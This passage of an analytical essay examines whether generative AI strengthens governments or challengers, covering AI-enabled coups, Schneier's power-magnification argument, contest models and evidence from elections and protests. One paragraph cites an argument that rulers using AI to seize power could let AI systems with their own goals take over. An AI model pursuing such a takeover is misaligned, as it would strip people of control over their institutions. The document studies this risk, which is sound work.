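A different reply is that many officials would have to approve their own replacement. Generals and civil servants write the specifications and sign the contracts, and they have good reasons to delay. Davidson and colleagues expect competition between armies to overcome much of this reluctance, and they fear that a crisis would let leaders skip the usual checks. A government can also stop filling vacancies, so that no official has to approve their own dismissal. Still, this reply depends on institutions, so it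 should outlast replies that depend on the shortcomings of today's models. Better AI weakens it only indirectly, by increasing the disadvantages of refusing it.

Developers could also build refusal into the AI. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. One passage, quoted in the California Law Review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic makes the request. Such refusals could preserve the check that soldiers now provide, but the check would be more fragile, because retraining one model changes every copy, while a ruler has to win over soldiers one by one.

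A ruler who relies on AI must also trust it. A comment on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong post about the work of Davidson and colleagues, argues that someone who uses AI to seize power will find it hard to also use people to control the AI, which would make it easy for AI systems with their own goals to take over. This risk should make a careful ruler hesitate, though it does little to reassure everyone else.

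The most important reply is that legislatures, courts, opposition parties and newsrooms can use AI too. Davidson and colleagues accept that a small group would struggle to take over a country if everyone had the same AI capabilities, so they recommend sharing access widely. Amodei answers that defences will work only if the defenders have comparably powerful AI. He adds that a balance of AI power between countries would not protect the people inside them, because each government could still repress a population without powerful AI of its own.

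This reply weakens as the gap grows between the best models and those that challengers can use. Open-weight models are now some months behind the best. If AI speeds up AI research, a lag of the same few months could mean a much larger difference in ability. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates in the first four months after AI fully automates this research.

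### What each argument predicts

If generative AI strengthens governments by letting them read many more people's messages, the effects should be visible soon. Where police can read messages, they should find protest organisers earlier, and large protests should become rarer than in similar countries where people use encrypted apps. Research on Chinese police purchases of facial recognition offers an older test of the same idea. More people with no public profile should also get into trouble over private remarks, because governments will no longer have to choose a few suspects to watch. If governments buy these tools but keep arresting the same well-known activists at the same rate, the tools matter less than critics fear. In democracies, the effect should appear first among protesters and immigrants, and only later, if at all, in election results.

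The cooperation argument depends on AI that can replace officials and soldiers, so it predicts very little about recent elections or protests. Early signs of the shift it describes would be that a growing share of police and administrative work is done without anyone who could refuse, a falling share of tax revenue comes from wages, and government AI follows a leader's orders even when they break the law. The argument would be wrong if governments automated most of this work and strikes, resignations and mass protests still forced them to back down as often as before.

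## The case that existing differences are magnified or little changes

The security writer Bruce Schneier has argued since 2013 that technology magnifies the power people already have, so small groups gain first and large institutions gain more later. Generative AI could also leave political rivals roughly where they were. Simon and Altay (2025) argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that commentators have overestimated AI's effect on elections, because persuading voters is hard, attention is scarce and trust depends on things AI can't supply.

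Schneier writes about power of every kind, including policing, while Simon and Altay write mainly about elections in democracies. Both views could be right if AI changes few votes but makes the police much more effective.

### The quick and the strong

Schneier set out his argument in *The Battle for Power on the Internet* (2013). It has four steps:

1. A new technology gives more power to anyone who uses it.
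2. Dissidents, criminals and other loosely organised people start using it first, because they have no bureaucracy to hold them back.
3. Governments and large companies take longer to learn, but they have more power to magnify.
4. So the quick take an early lead and lose it when the strong catch up.

Syrian dissidents used Facebook to organise, and the government used it to identify dissidents to arrest. Schneier calls the delay before institutions catch up a "security gap". By his account, police needed about a decade to catch up with internet criminals. He expected such gaps to grow as technology changed faster, which would repeatedly give challengers a temporary lead.

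He also thought that the internet let scattered groups coordinate for the first time, while it helped institutions such as governments do more of the coordination they could already do. The groups' advantage might outlast any head start.

By the time of *The Quick vs the Strong* (2017), Schneier thought trends favoured the strong, because a few companies controlled more and more of the internet and governments were tightening their hold on it. But he expected the balance to move in cycles, and thought newer technologies could shift it back within 20 years. Generative AI fits this reasoning only in part, because although a few companies run the most capable models, anyone with suitable computers can run an open-weight one.

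His co-author Nathan Sanders applies the idea to AI in Jacobsen's interview *Rewiring Democracy*, where he calls AI "fundamentally a power magnifying technology". Sanders thinks the weak and the powerful can both benefit, but that the powerful are better placed to get the most out of it. Some of his colleagues in Massachusetts are testing whether AI can help groups agree on policy proposals, while the ruler of Dubai has promised to use AI to plan legislation. Sanders points out that he couldn't do what the ruler plans with any future version of ChatGPT, however good, because he doesn't rule anywhere.

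Holding office also gives a leader control over the AI that does the state's work. Civil servants can stall, but Schneier and Sanders note in *Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?* that changing an AI model's instructions is trivially easy. Their example of a government doing something similar, from *AI Use by the US Government* (2026), is a US health department agency that hired Palantir to scan all grant applications and flag those out of line with the administration's policies. Schneier and Sanders still don't expect the strong to gain everywhere, because they have hopes for challengers in safe seats.

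The claim that institutions adopt late is probably the weakest step in the argument today. In April 2026, the US government disclosed 3,611 active or planned uses of AI, 70% more than in the last year of the Biden administration. Many of these may be plans or older kinds of AI, and the list doesn't show whether small groups were faster. But some large organisations didn't wait a decade. Schneier and Sanders found that the Republican National Committee had reported spending just under $10,000 on OpenAI's products, the most of any American campaign or committee. Because a national party can start using a chatbot for so little money, a challenger's head start may last only months.

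### What the contest model adds

"Magnifies power" could mean several things, and they have different consequences for the weaker side. The contest model makes the differences clear. In its simplest form, the weaker side's chance of winning is

w ÷ (w + s),

where w is the weaker side's effective effort and s is the stronger side's. Effective effort means work that influences the result, so a video nobody watches adds nothing. Suppose the weaker side starts with 1 unit and the stronger side with 9. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

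| What changes | Weaker side | Stronger side | Weaker side's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| AI multiplies both efforts by ten | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| AI gives each side 3 free units | 4 | 12 | 25% |
| AI doubles only the stronger side's effort | 1 | 18 | about 5% |
| Taking part costs each side 2 units | shut out | 7 | 0% |
| AI cuts that cost to 0.5 units | 0.5 | 8.5 | about 6% |

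In this model, if software makes every existing worker on both sides ten times as productive, both efforts grow tenfold and the weaker side's chance stays at 10%. Schneier's strong institutions would increase their advantage only if the software multiplied their effort by more than their rivals'.

His sequence also depends on timing. If only the weaker side has adopted AI, it has 10 units against 9 and a 53% chance of winning. Once the stronger side gets the same multiplier, the weaker side's chance falls back to 10%, and if the stronger side's multiplier is 20, it falls to about 5%. So a temporary lead can matter a lot if an election falls within it. A challenger who wins that election gains the advantages of office.

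The free units represent the staffing argument, but the weaker side's chance rises to 25% only if every free unit counts in full. If voters ignore most of the extra material and each free unit counts for only a tenth as much, the two sides' efforts are 1.3 and 9.3, and the weaker side's chance is about 12%.

AI may instead be useful mainly to people who own another resource, such as a detailed voter file or a store of intercepted messages. Doubling only the stronger side's effort represents this possibility.

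The entry cost is what a side must spend before it can compete, such as the cost of producing a first television advertisement. A side with 1 unit can't pay an entry cost of 2, but if the cost drops to 0.5, it can pay and still have half a unit left. Both sides save the same amount, but only the weaker side goes from no chance of winning to some chance. It will still lose about 17 times out of 18, so cheaper entry should produce many more new candidates than new winners.

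The formula may overstate small contenders' chances, since a large lead in effort can be worth more than its proportional share. Squaring each side's effort before calculating the shares cuts a small contender's starting chance from 10% to about 1%, and its chance with free units from 25% to 10%. Multiplying both sides' effort equally still doesn't change the chances. AI probably does all of these things at once, and whether the weaker side gains overall depends on which effect is largest.

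### Attack, defence and scale

The contest model assumes that only the ratio between the two sides matters. Research on war and computer security gives a reason to doubt this, because the same spending may buy more for an attacker than for a defender, or the reverse. This is called the offence-defence balance. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, compare the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the defender's forces. If it takes $3 million to defeat a $1 million defence, the balance is 3 to 1.

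Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that the ratio of attack to defence spending needed for a successful attack might change as both sides spend more. A fixed three-to-one ratio would imply that $6 million is just enough to defeat a $2 million defence.

One of their models concerns software flaws. Suppose a program has ten undiscovered flaws, and the attacker can exploit a flaw only if the defender hasn't found it as well. Each unit of effort finds one flaw on average, and the two sides search independently. If A is the attacker's effort and D the defender's, neither above ten, the attacker can expect to end up with A × (10 − D) ÷ 10 usable flaws. When both sides spend the same amount, the results are:

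- with 1 unit each, 0.9 usable flaws;
- with 5 units each, 2.5;
- with 8 units each, 1.6;
- with 10 units each, none.

More spending on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern for invasions. When both armies are small, adding soldiers to each mainly helps the attacker push troops through gaps in the border, but eventually the defender has enough troops to close the gaps.

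Garfinkel and Dafoe give conditions that together produce this pattern. Fully covering a weak point must make the defender safe there, and a defender who spends enough must be able to cover every weak point. At lower spending, the attacker must be able to find some gaps, and getting through even one must bring the attacker some success. But Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a warship could ever block every path a missile might take, so in that case more missiles on both sides would probably keep helping the attacker.

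The state is the attacker in some activities and the defender in others. It attacks when it surveils a protest group and looks for a gap in its secrecy, such as one member who uses an unencrypted app. It defends when a newsroom searches its contracts for evidence of bribery. A technology that favours attackers would help both the police looking for protesters and the newsroom looking for bribery. Whether AI favours attack or defence therefore doesn't determine whether it favours governments.

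The conditions also fit politics badly. A protest movement has to recruit strangers to grow, so it can't cover every weak point, and more effort on both sides might keep helping the police. A ministry that discovers its own bribery can hide the file, but it can't undo the bribery the way a programmer fixes a flaw. In elections, each party attacks and defends at the same time, and no amount of campaigning can permanently prevent a rival from winning over a voter.

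Even where the theory fits, defenders have to spend money on defence. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes this point about companies' computer security, and it applies at least as much to a civic group with six employees. Specialists also disagree about AI's effect on computer security, where the theory fits best. *Deception and Detection* argues that automation has more to offer defenders than attackers. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several meanings of the balance between attack and defence, including how difficult attacks are and how much damage they do, and questions whether asking which side is ahead is very useful.

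Past forecasts were often poor too. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, recall that most analysts before the First World War failed to see how strongly machine guns and barbed wire favoured defence. Their work still supports a narrower point, that equal growth on both sides doesn't always cancel out. For example, if a police force goes from reading a sample of messages to reading all of them, a tenfold increase in protesters' output doesn't reopen the gaps in its coverage.

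### Why elections might hardly change

Simon and Altay mostly answer people who fear that AI will fill elections with more convincing falsehoods. But their reasons apply to honest campaigning too, so they count against the hope that AI will help candidates with little money compete.

- Attention is limited. A message has no effect unless somebody sees it, and voters already get more political messages than they can take in. Extra material matters only if people wanted more than they could find.
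- Persuasion is hard. Voters come to an election with party loyalties, social ties and interests of their own. Simon and Altay cite a review of 40 field experiments which found that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom Americans chose in general elections. They see little evidence that AI-written messages do much better than good existing ones.
- Trust belongs to the source. A poor phone video shared by the BBC will have more impact than a polished one from an ordinary account, because people trust the BBC to have checked it. AI can improve the video but not the sender's reputation.
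- Personal messages need data and delivery. Large parties can combine official voter files with data they buy or collect online, while small parties often can't afford to. Both still have to pay to reach each voter.
- Campaigns are slow to change. After the 2024 American election, Higher Ground Labs, an investment group aligned with the Democrats, reported that most campaign teams had used AI only for low-stakes work such as drafting emails. Many staff didn't know how to do more with it.

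The argument about data and delivery supports magnification more than it supports no change, since large parties have more of both. Simon and Altay accept that better-resourced parties might gain in the short to medium term, but note that political rivals have usually copied each other's innovations, which could let them catch up. Schneier expects nearly the reverse sequence, in which the weak lead at first and the strong then overtake them.

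Their evidence comes mainly from the elections of 2023 and 2024. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, confirmed just 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes in the 2024 British general election, and 11 in the European and French elections combined. In India, a study of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages found AI-generated content in fewer than two dozen. Simon and Altay conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on elections but not subtler ones.

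That conclusion is reasonable for viral fakes but weaker for the question of who gains power, because a count of fakes leaves out campaigns that used AI to translate leaflets or research an opponent. Simon and Altay add that mass persuasion by AI would probably have shown up in, for example, gaps between polls and results. But if AI had changed people's minds before they were polled, the polls would have matched the results anyway.

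The evidence is also getting old. By October 2026, campaigns in the four American states that Schneier and Sanders examined had reported about ten times as much spending on AI as in all of 2024. The amounts are small and exclude consultants' spending, but the increase suggests that 2024 was too early to show what campaigns do with these tools.

The limits on attention and trust don't depend much on how good the models are, so those arguments should still hold as models improve. The argument about delivery costs looks less secure, because it relies on few people turning to chatbots for politics unprompted. In a survey that Simon and Altay cite, only 7% of people used generative AI for political news and information. If that share grows a lot, the companies that run the chatbots may end up with more influence than any party.

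Early evidence from Japan suggests that some voters will talk to a party's AI. Team Mirai, a new party, built an AI interviewer that asks voters for their views on policy. It has held 16,000 interviews, and the party has changed its platform in response to what people said. Team Mirai now has 12 seats in the national parliament, though the interviewer may not be why it won them, and 16,000 interviews is a small number for a national electorate. Still, a party willing to listen may find it easier to start conversations with voters than one that only wants to persuade them.

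Simon and Altay limit their argument to democracies. Where the government has largely settled the election result in advance, they say, AI doesn't need to make a difference, and internet blackouts, surveillance and violence are greater threats. They accept that AI might strengthen those tools and that there is little research on this. Their case therefore gives no reason to dismiss the reading argument, which is about surveillance and doesn't depend on changing anyone's vote.

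They also warn that alarm about AI could lead governments to pass broad laws that restrict legitimate political speech. Incumbents could then gain from the fear of AI even where AI had changed very little.

### What would refute each view

If Schneier is right, challengers' results should improve when they adopt a new AI tool and fall back once incumbents adopt it too. He would be wrong about the first stage if governments and large parties regularly put new tools to use before small groups did, and about the second if challengers kept their early gains after incumbents caught up. Testing this requires recording when each side in a contest adopted a tool and then following the results over several elections. Researchers have tested similar hypotheses about earlier digital tools, called equalisation (the gap between strong and weak narrows) and normalisation (the strong come to dominate the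 new tool as they did the old ones).

He expects cycles, which makes the broader theory hard to refute, because almost any shift in power could belong to some stage of a cycle. Following a single technology from its first users to its last is a fairer test.

Simon and Altay would be wrong if AI-made messages in real campaigns moved vote shares by several percentage points at an ordinary advertising cost. They would also be wrong if large numbers of people asked chatbots how to vote and followed the advice, or if unknown sources regularly won mass audiences and trust through AI content alone. They call for further research on the effect of personalised messages and on which information providers gain or lose from AI.

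A single close election wouldn't settle the question. If AI moved half a percent of votes in a race decided by less than that, Simon and Altay would still be right that the effect was small, but it would have changed which party took office.

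## What earlier digital tools did for large and small contenders

Schneier's idea that the quick gain first and the strong then overtake them is similar to a debate in political science. Since parties put up their first websites, researchers have been testing two hypotheses, equalisation and normalisation. Supporters of equalisation expect a new tool to narrow the gap between weak and strong contenders, because it is cheap and lets the weak reach voters without going through newspapers or television. Using the tool well takes money and skilled staff, however, so supporters of normalisation expect the strong to dominate.

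*Normalising or Equalising Party Competition?* (Gibson and McAllister, 2015) describes how findings have alternated between the web helping small parties catch up and it favouring large ones. A study of Britain's 1997 election found that the web gave small parties more equal exposure than other media did. By the early 2000s, most studies found that large parties had better websites, with more information and more ways to take part or donate. Free platforms such as Facebook and YouTube then revived hopes that small parties could compete more equally, and small Scandinavian parties were at least as active on them as large ones.

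Rachel Gibson later turned this history into a four-phase model, summarised in *The coming of age for paid digital campaigning* (Vanden Eynde, Put and Maddens, 2022). Challengers first experiment with email and websites. Professionals then make those tools more sophisticated and expensive, so richer candidates pull ahead. Social media starts another round of cheap experiments, which professionals and rising costs again bring to an end. Gibson explains the pattern by the cost of using a tool well, whereas Schneier explains it by how slowly institutions learn.

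### Ways of measuring the gap

Most of this research counts what campaigns do, such as whether a candidate has a website or how often a party posts. Less of it measures how the audience responds, and even less measures votes or donations. Counts of online activity, like counts of AI use, don't measure its effects, so Gibson and McAllister also look at votes. They cite a study of British Columbia, where fringe parties did about as well after the internet arrived as before.

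Fischer and Gilardi (2023), in *Level Playing Field or Politics as Usual?*, distinguish absolute equalisation, where the weaker side outperforms the stronger one online, from relative equalisation, where the gap is smaller online than offline. A party with a tenth of the newspaper advertisements and a third of the Facebook posts would be a case of relative equalisation, because it is still behind on Facebook but by less than in newspapers.

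"Weak" in these studies often means small rather than out of office. The Australian Labor Party, for example, was large both in opposition, until late 2007, and in government afterward. A finding that large parties dominate the web therefore provides little evidence by itself about whether incumbents do.

### Australian candidates, 2001 to 2010

Gibson and McAllister used surveys of candidates at four consecutive Australian elections to compare the two major political forces, Labor and the Liberal–National coalition, with the Greens, then the largest minor party.

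| Share of candidates using the tool | Liberal–National | Labor | Greens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal website, 2001 | 56% | 41% | 26% |
| Personal website, 2004 | 53% | 42% | 55% |
| Personal website, 2007 | 64% | 49% | 27% |
| Personal website, 2010 | 83% | 69% | 31% |
| Social networking page, 2007 | 35% | 30% | 37% |
| Social networking page, 2010 | 48% | 49% | 62% |
| Blog, 2007 | 13% | 6% | 20% |
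| Blog, 2010 | 36% | 34% | 19% |

The large parties led on websites throughout, except in 2004, and their lead grew. The Coalition had more websites than Labor both in government in 2007 and in opposition in 2010, so holding office doesn't seem to explain the difference. The Greens' lead on social networks is small enough to be due to chance.

Blogs come closest to the expected sequence, since the Greens were ahead in 2007 and behind in 2010. Neither gap appears to be due to chance. But the 2007 survey asked candidates which tools they had provided, while the 2010 survey asked how important each tool had been to them, so the different wording may explain some of the reversal.

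Gibson and McAllister then compared candidates' votes in 2007 and 2010, allowing for incumbency, hours of traditional campaigning, numbers of party workers and other factors. Labor candidates with a personal website won about 2.4 percentage points more, though the statistical evidence is weak. A website made no measurable difference for Green candidates. Greens who used more social media did better, but a candidate one standard deviation above average in social media use won only about 0.4 points more. Incumbency added 13 to 14 points.

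None of this shows that the tools caused the votes. A good website may just be a sign of a well-run campaign. Coalition candidates who used more social media did worse, and Gibson and McAllister suspect that those with little chance of winning turned to it as a last resort. They conclude that Australia was moving towards normalisation overall.

### Belgian budgets and Swiss referendums

Belgium banned paid online campaign advertising until its 2019 federal election, so that election is a good place to observe candidates using it for the first time. Vanden Eynde and colleagues collected the official spending declarations of 1,798 candidates. Among the 1,425 who spent anything, 89% of incumbents paid for digital campaigning (online advertisements, email or a campaign website), compared with 76% of challengers.

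That looks like normalisation, but incumbents had far more money. After controlling for total spending, each candidate's legal spending limit and other differences, Vanden Eynde and colleagues found that an incumbent's odds of buying any digital campaigning were about 59% lower than a challenger's. Among candidates who bought some, challengers spent a larger share of their budgets on it, an average of 16% against incumbents' 13%. Vanden Eynde and colleagues call this strong support for equalisation.

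This evidence supports a rather narrow version of the claim that digital tools help challengers. The average incumbent spent €25,618 on the whole campaign and the average challenger €3,789. Challengers put a larger share of their budgets into digital campaigning, but applying the average shares to those budgets gives roughly €3,300 of digital spending for an incumbent and €600 for a challenger, so the incumbent could still buy about five times as much. The declarations also leave out everything that candidates did online for free.

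Fischer and Gilardi studied all 91 Swiss national votes on policy proposals from 2010 to 2020. They counted the free posts that 473 parties, unions, associations and other organisations published on Facebook in the four weeks before each vote. The government camp, meaning everyone on the government's side of the question, published 10,211 posts, and the challenger camp published 8,047.

Challengers' posts drew an average of 64 likes, comments, shares and other reactions each, against 39 for the government camp's. Multiplying these averages by the number of posts gives about 515,000 reactions for challengers and 398,000 for the government camp, even though challengers posted less in total. The government camp posted more partly because it had more active organisations, an average of 46 per campaign against 27. A typical challenger organisation posted about 32% more than a typical organisation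 on the government's side.

Swiss law bars campaign advertising on radio and television, so newspapers are the natural offline comparison. In votes on popular initiatives, where citizens propose a change to the constitution, the government camp placed more newspaper advertisements than its opponents 71% of the time, but published more Facebook posts only 59% of the time. Facebook was on average more balanced than newspapers, especially from 2014 onwards. Price explains some of the difference. A quarter-page advertisement in the tabloid *Blick* cost 11,300 francs, while a Facebook post required only the writer's time.

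Fischer and Gilardi did not test whether better Facebook campaigns won more referendums. Swiss challengers also aren't always weak, because a governing party that disagrees with the official position joins the challenger camp for that vote and brings its money and members.

### Votes and donations in American races

Gainous, Segal and Wagner (2018), in *Is the equalization/normalization lens dead?*, tested whether the link between congressional candidates' reach on social media and their electoral success depended on how much they spent. Big spenders got more out of social media in 2012, but small spenders did by 2016. This is the reverse of what we would expect if early gains for the weak normally gave way to dominance by the strong. Gainous and colleagues suggest that traditional campaigning had drawn attention to candidates' social media in 2012, and that this mattered less once far more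 voters were using the platforms. Two elections can't establish a trend, and candidates with a large following differ from others in many ways, but the result is evidence against a fixed order of events.

Donations allow a better test of cause and effect. In *Social Media and Political Contributions*, Petrova, Sen and Yildirim (2020) studied 1,834 politicians running for Congress who had opened Twitter accounts by 2014. Donations might rise after a candidate joins Twitter just because the campaign is getting started. The researchers therefore compared donations in the weeks just before and just after each politician joined, and checked whether the change was larger in states with high Twitter use than in states with low use. A fundraising drive should work regardless of how many people use Twitter, but Twitter itself should help more where more people use it.

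Politicians who had never been elected to Congress raised more money after joining Twitter. In the month they joined, their weekly donations of under $1,000 rose by 4.7% more in states with heavy Twitter use than in states with light use at 2009 levels of use, and by 41.4% more at 2014 levels. Politicians who had already served in Congress saw no measurable gain. Campaign spending, television advertising and news coverage didn't jump at the same time, which makes other explanations less likely.

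The money came mostly from people who had not given to the candidate before. The gain was larger for candidates who weren't yet on Facebook and for those whose tweets contained more information. This suggests that Twitter helped by making unknown candidates known, which would explain why well-known ones gained nothing.

Over a whole campaign, the effect is modest. Petrova and colleagues put it at between 1% and 3.1% of a new House candidate's total fundraising, depending on how long the boost lasted. The average new candidate raised about $250,000, so the extra money came to between $2,500 and $7,700. The larger effect for 2014 comes from applying one estimate for the whole period to the wider use of Twitter that year, so it doesn't show whether newcomers kept their advantage over experienced politicians as Twitter matured.

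### Who buys online advertisements

Facebook let many more American candidates advertise. In 2018, fewer than 10% of state legislative candidates advertised on television, while close to 40% advertised on Facebook, according to television monitoring data and Facebook's archive of political advertisements. In those races, challengers were more likely than incumbents to buy Facebook advertisements. Candidates can aim online advertisements at residents of a small district, whereas a television station broadcasts to a whole media market, most of which may lie outside the district.

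In races for higher office, online advertising has become a business for professionals. Digital spending in federal races grew from $43 million in the 2004 cycle to $2.4 billion in 2020, according to research cited in *Election Advertising on Meta, Google, and Snapchat in 2024* (Fowler, Floyd and colleagues, 2025). That growth fits the later phases of Gibson's model, but incumbents don't always spend the most. In the 2024 Texas Senate race, the losing challenger, Colin Allred, spent about $17.1 million on Meta and Google, nearly four times as much as Senator Ted Cruz.

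In the last two presidential elections, by contrast, the side that held the White House spent more on the two platforms. It lost both times. In 2020, President Trump's campaign spent $276 million and Joe Biden's $213 million. In 2024, Biden and then Kamala Harris spent $325 million between them and Trump $89 million. These totals leave out spending by outside groups, and the losers might have done worse with fewer advertisements. Still, judging power by online spending would have meant picking the wrong winner in all three contests.

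### Protest, phones and trust in government

Elections mostly show whether a digital tool helps people win votes, but protest movements need a tool that lets large numbers of people agree on a time and place and see that others are coming.

The best evidence that social media makes protests more likely comes from Russia, where fraud in the December 2011 parliamentary election set off a wave of them. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) examines whether VK, the country's most popular social network, had this effect in 625 cities, 133 of which had a protest on the first weekend after the vote. Comparing cities with many and few VK users would not be enough, because people in some cities may be both more interested in technology and more inclined to protest.

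Enikolopov and colleagues used VK's early history as a natural experiment to isolate the effect of VK itself. Pavel Durov launched it in 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University, and its first users were mainly students there. They drew in friends and relatives at home, so cities that happened to have sent more students to the university while Durov was there still had more VK users in 2011. Cities that had sent more students several years earlier or later did not.

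"Social Media and Protest Participation" found that 10% more VK users in a city increased the number of protesters by 19% and the chance of a protest by 4.6 percentage points. The abstract gives the second figure as 4.6%, which would be a much smaller effect, and the paper has an online corrigendum, so the exact sizes need some caution. VK use in 2011 did not predict protests in the same cities before VK existed, which makes it less likely that cities with more VK users were already more prone to protest.

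But VK also increased support for the government. Pro-government candidates and parties won more votes in cities with more users in 2008, 2011 and 2012, and posts on the network were not, on average, hostile to the regime. VK seems to have helped people who were already angry to organise, without making more people angry. Two other results fit this explanation. The effect on protest was stronger in larger cities, where coordination is harder. Large cities whose users were split between VK and Facebook also had fewer protests, although people discussed the fraud on both networks.

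Mobile phones in Africa also led to more protests, but only during economic downturns. Manacorda and Tesei found this by matching yearly data on phone use with protests across the continent, divided into squares 55 kilometres wide. *The Effect of Internet on Political Mobilization* (Ackermann, Angus and colleagues, 2018) summarises their result. Phones apparently do little to increase protest unless people already have a grievance.

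Ackermann and colleagues studied how the internet affected protest worldwide from 2006 to 2012, using slowdowns in the global network. Accidents, such as ships' anchors cutting undersea cables, caused many of these slowdowns. Districts with many internet users were more likely to have a protest in weeks when the network ran well, and the effect was stronger in less democratic countries. The paper is a preliminary draft, so its results may have changed. More protest also does not necessarily bring more success. Chenoweth's figures show that nonviolent campaigns have succeeded less often since 2010, while social media was spreading.

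Mobile internet has done more direct damage to incumbents. Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021), combined data on the spread of 3G mobile networks with opinion surveys from more than 100 countries. On average, people approved less of their government as 3G arrived, but only where the government didn't censor the internet. The fall was steeper where the internet was uncensored but the traditional media were censored. In Europe, ruling parties lost votes as 3G spread and populist opposition parties gained votes, while other opposition parties did not.

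VK raised support for the government in Russia, but 3G lowered it in the worldwide results. This may be because 3G gave people the whole internet, including news that their own television stations wouldn't carry, while VK gave them posts by other users.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers measure. In Switzerland, the government camp posted more, but its challengers drew more reactions. In Belgium, challengers spent a larger share of their budgets on digital campaigning, while incumbents spent more money on it. A study that used only one of these measures could report either equalisation or normalisation from the same campaigns, depending on which it used.

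Electoral rules and the media matter as well. *Online electoral competition in different settings* (Strandberg, 2008) compared existing studies from different countries to see which conditions went with which result. Studies mostly found normalisation where offline conditions, especially the electoral system, already favoured large parties. A good website won't change a small party's prospects if the voting system gives it almost no chance of a seat. Studies tended to find equalisation where small parties had a better media environment online than offline. The Swiss ban on broadcast campaigning and the censored television in the 3G research fit this pattern, since an online channel is most useful to people who are shut out of the others.

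The results also depend on how widely a tool has been adopted, but not in a consistent direction. The early history of websites fits the expected sequence, and Australian blogs may too. But small spenders in American races benefited more from social media in 2016 than in 2012, and Swiss challengers had their strongest year on Facebook in 2020, a decade into the data. In Italy, according to a study that Ackermann and colleagues describe, broadband at first reduced turnout, and new political movements gained only later, when they used the internet to bring voters back.

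"Early weak, later strong" therefore doesn't hold as a general pattern. How long a tool has existed matters less than whether using it well has become expensive, which may or may not happen over time. Large parties pulled ahead on websites when a good one began to require designers and original content. Small contenders kept up on Facebook and Twitter for as long as posting was free and people would share their posts. Challengers can also gain even when incumbents aren't slow to learn. Experienced members of Congress could join Twitter as easily as anyone else, but they had little to gain from it because donors already knew who they were.

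### What carries over to generative AI

Generative AI lowers the costs that drove normalisation on the early web. A Green candidate who couldn't pay for a web designer in 2010 could today have a language model build and write the site. By Gibson's reasoning, that should help small contenders until good use of AI comes to depend on something expensive, such as specialist staff or detailed voter data. But the Australian results suggest the benefit may be modest, because personal websites made no measurable difference to the Greens' vote.

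The larger effects apply only partly to generative AI, because they came from distributing messages. The 19% rise in Russian protesters and the 41% rise in small donations to new politicians depended on the people already using VK and Twitter, so neither figure can be used to forecast AI's effects.

The advantage that earlier digital tools gave unknown candidates is the effect most likely to carry over to generative AI. A newcomer has more to tell voters than a familiar incumbent does, so cheaper ways of explaining a policy or translating a speech should help the newcomer more. That advantage will shrink if every candidate uses AI to post several times a day.

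## How parties and their opponents have used generative AI in elections

Researchers started listing cases of AI use in elections in 2024, when countries with more than half the world's population held major votes. The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body based in Switzerland, reviewed media reports from all 50 countries that held competitive national elections that year. Its report, *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), records 215 incidents across four-fifths of those countries. Nine in ten involved making content, such as a video, a recording or a post.

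Candidates and parties produced 25% of the incidents, foreign actors 20%, and other known sources 9%. The source of the remaining 46% is unknown. The published figures put candidates and parties in one category, so a president seeking re-election counts the same as someone standing for the first time. Even with the names of all the candidates and parties, one could divide only about 54 incidents between incumbents and challengers, roughly one per country.

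The list also depends on what journalists noticed, and they are more likely to report a faked recording than a translated leaflet. This probably inflates the share of incidents in which AI played a harmful role, which IPIE (2025) puts at 69% based on how the reports portrayed each incident. IPIE acknowledges that AI's effect on any particular election remains difficult to measure.

*The good, the bad, and the obscure* (Gulbrandsen, Just and Peters, 2026) combines data from two tracking projects to map which actors used generative AI in the 2024 elections and on which platforms. It sorts the uses into seven practices: informing, campaigning, dissenting, disinforming, defaming, impostering and spoofing. Challengers do most of the dissenting, but incumbents and challengers can both do the other six. This study, too, covers only uses that became public. Finding out who gained requires looking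 at individual contests.

### Pakistan, Indonesia and Belarus

Pakistan and Indonesia voted within a week of each other in February 2024. The best-known users of AI in those elections were a jailed former prime minister in Pakistan and a serving minister in Indonesia.

Before Pakistan's 2024 election, Imran Khan's party could barely hold rallies. In December 2023, Khan passed notes from prison to his lawyers, and the party turned them into a four-minute speech in an AI clone of his voice, which it played at an online rally. The party also lost the right to use its symbol, a cricket bat, on the ballot, which mattered because many voters in Pakistan can't read. Its candidates had to stand as independents, but they won about 93 of the 266 directly elected seats, more than any party did.

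Khan was the country's most popular politician before anyone heard the clone, and his party had a huge following online. Courts had sentenced him three times in the ten days before the vote, which angered his supporters. Any of these could explain the result without AI. Despite the result, two rival parties formed the government and Khan stayed in prison.

Prabowo Subianto was Indonesia's defence minister and had lost two presidential elections when he ran again in 2024. Activists accused him of human rights abuses as a special forces commander in the 1990s. His campaign presented him as a cuddly grandfather, using a chubby-cheeked cartoon made with an AI image generator. He won almost 59% of the vote, enough to avoid a second round.

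Prabowo also had the tacit backing of the outgoing president, Joko Widodo, who was very popular and whose son was Prabowo's running mate. Widodo had beaten Prabowo in both earlier elections, and his change from opponent to backer is enough to explain Prabowo's success without the cartoon.

If AI made a difference in either country, it was more likely in Pakistan. Without AI, Khan had no good substitute for his own voice. Prabowo's well-funded campaign could have hired any illustrator to draw his cartoon, so AI saved it money.

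The chatbot candidate in Belarus had the same purpose as Khan's clone, but the authorities let no opposition party compete in the parliamentary election of February 2024, and government loyalists took all 110 seats. The result is not evidence that the chatbot failed to persuade people, because they had no opposition party to vote for.

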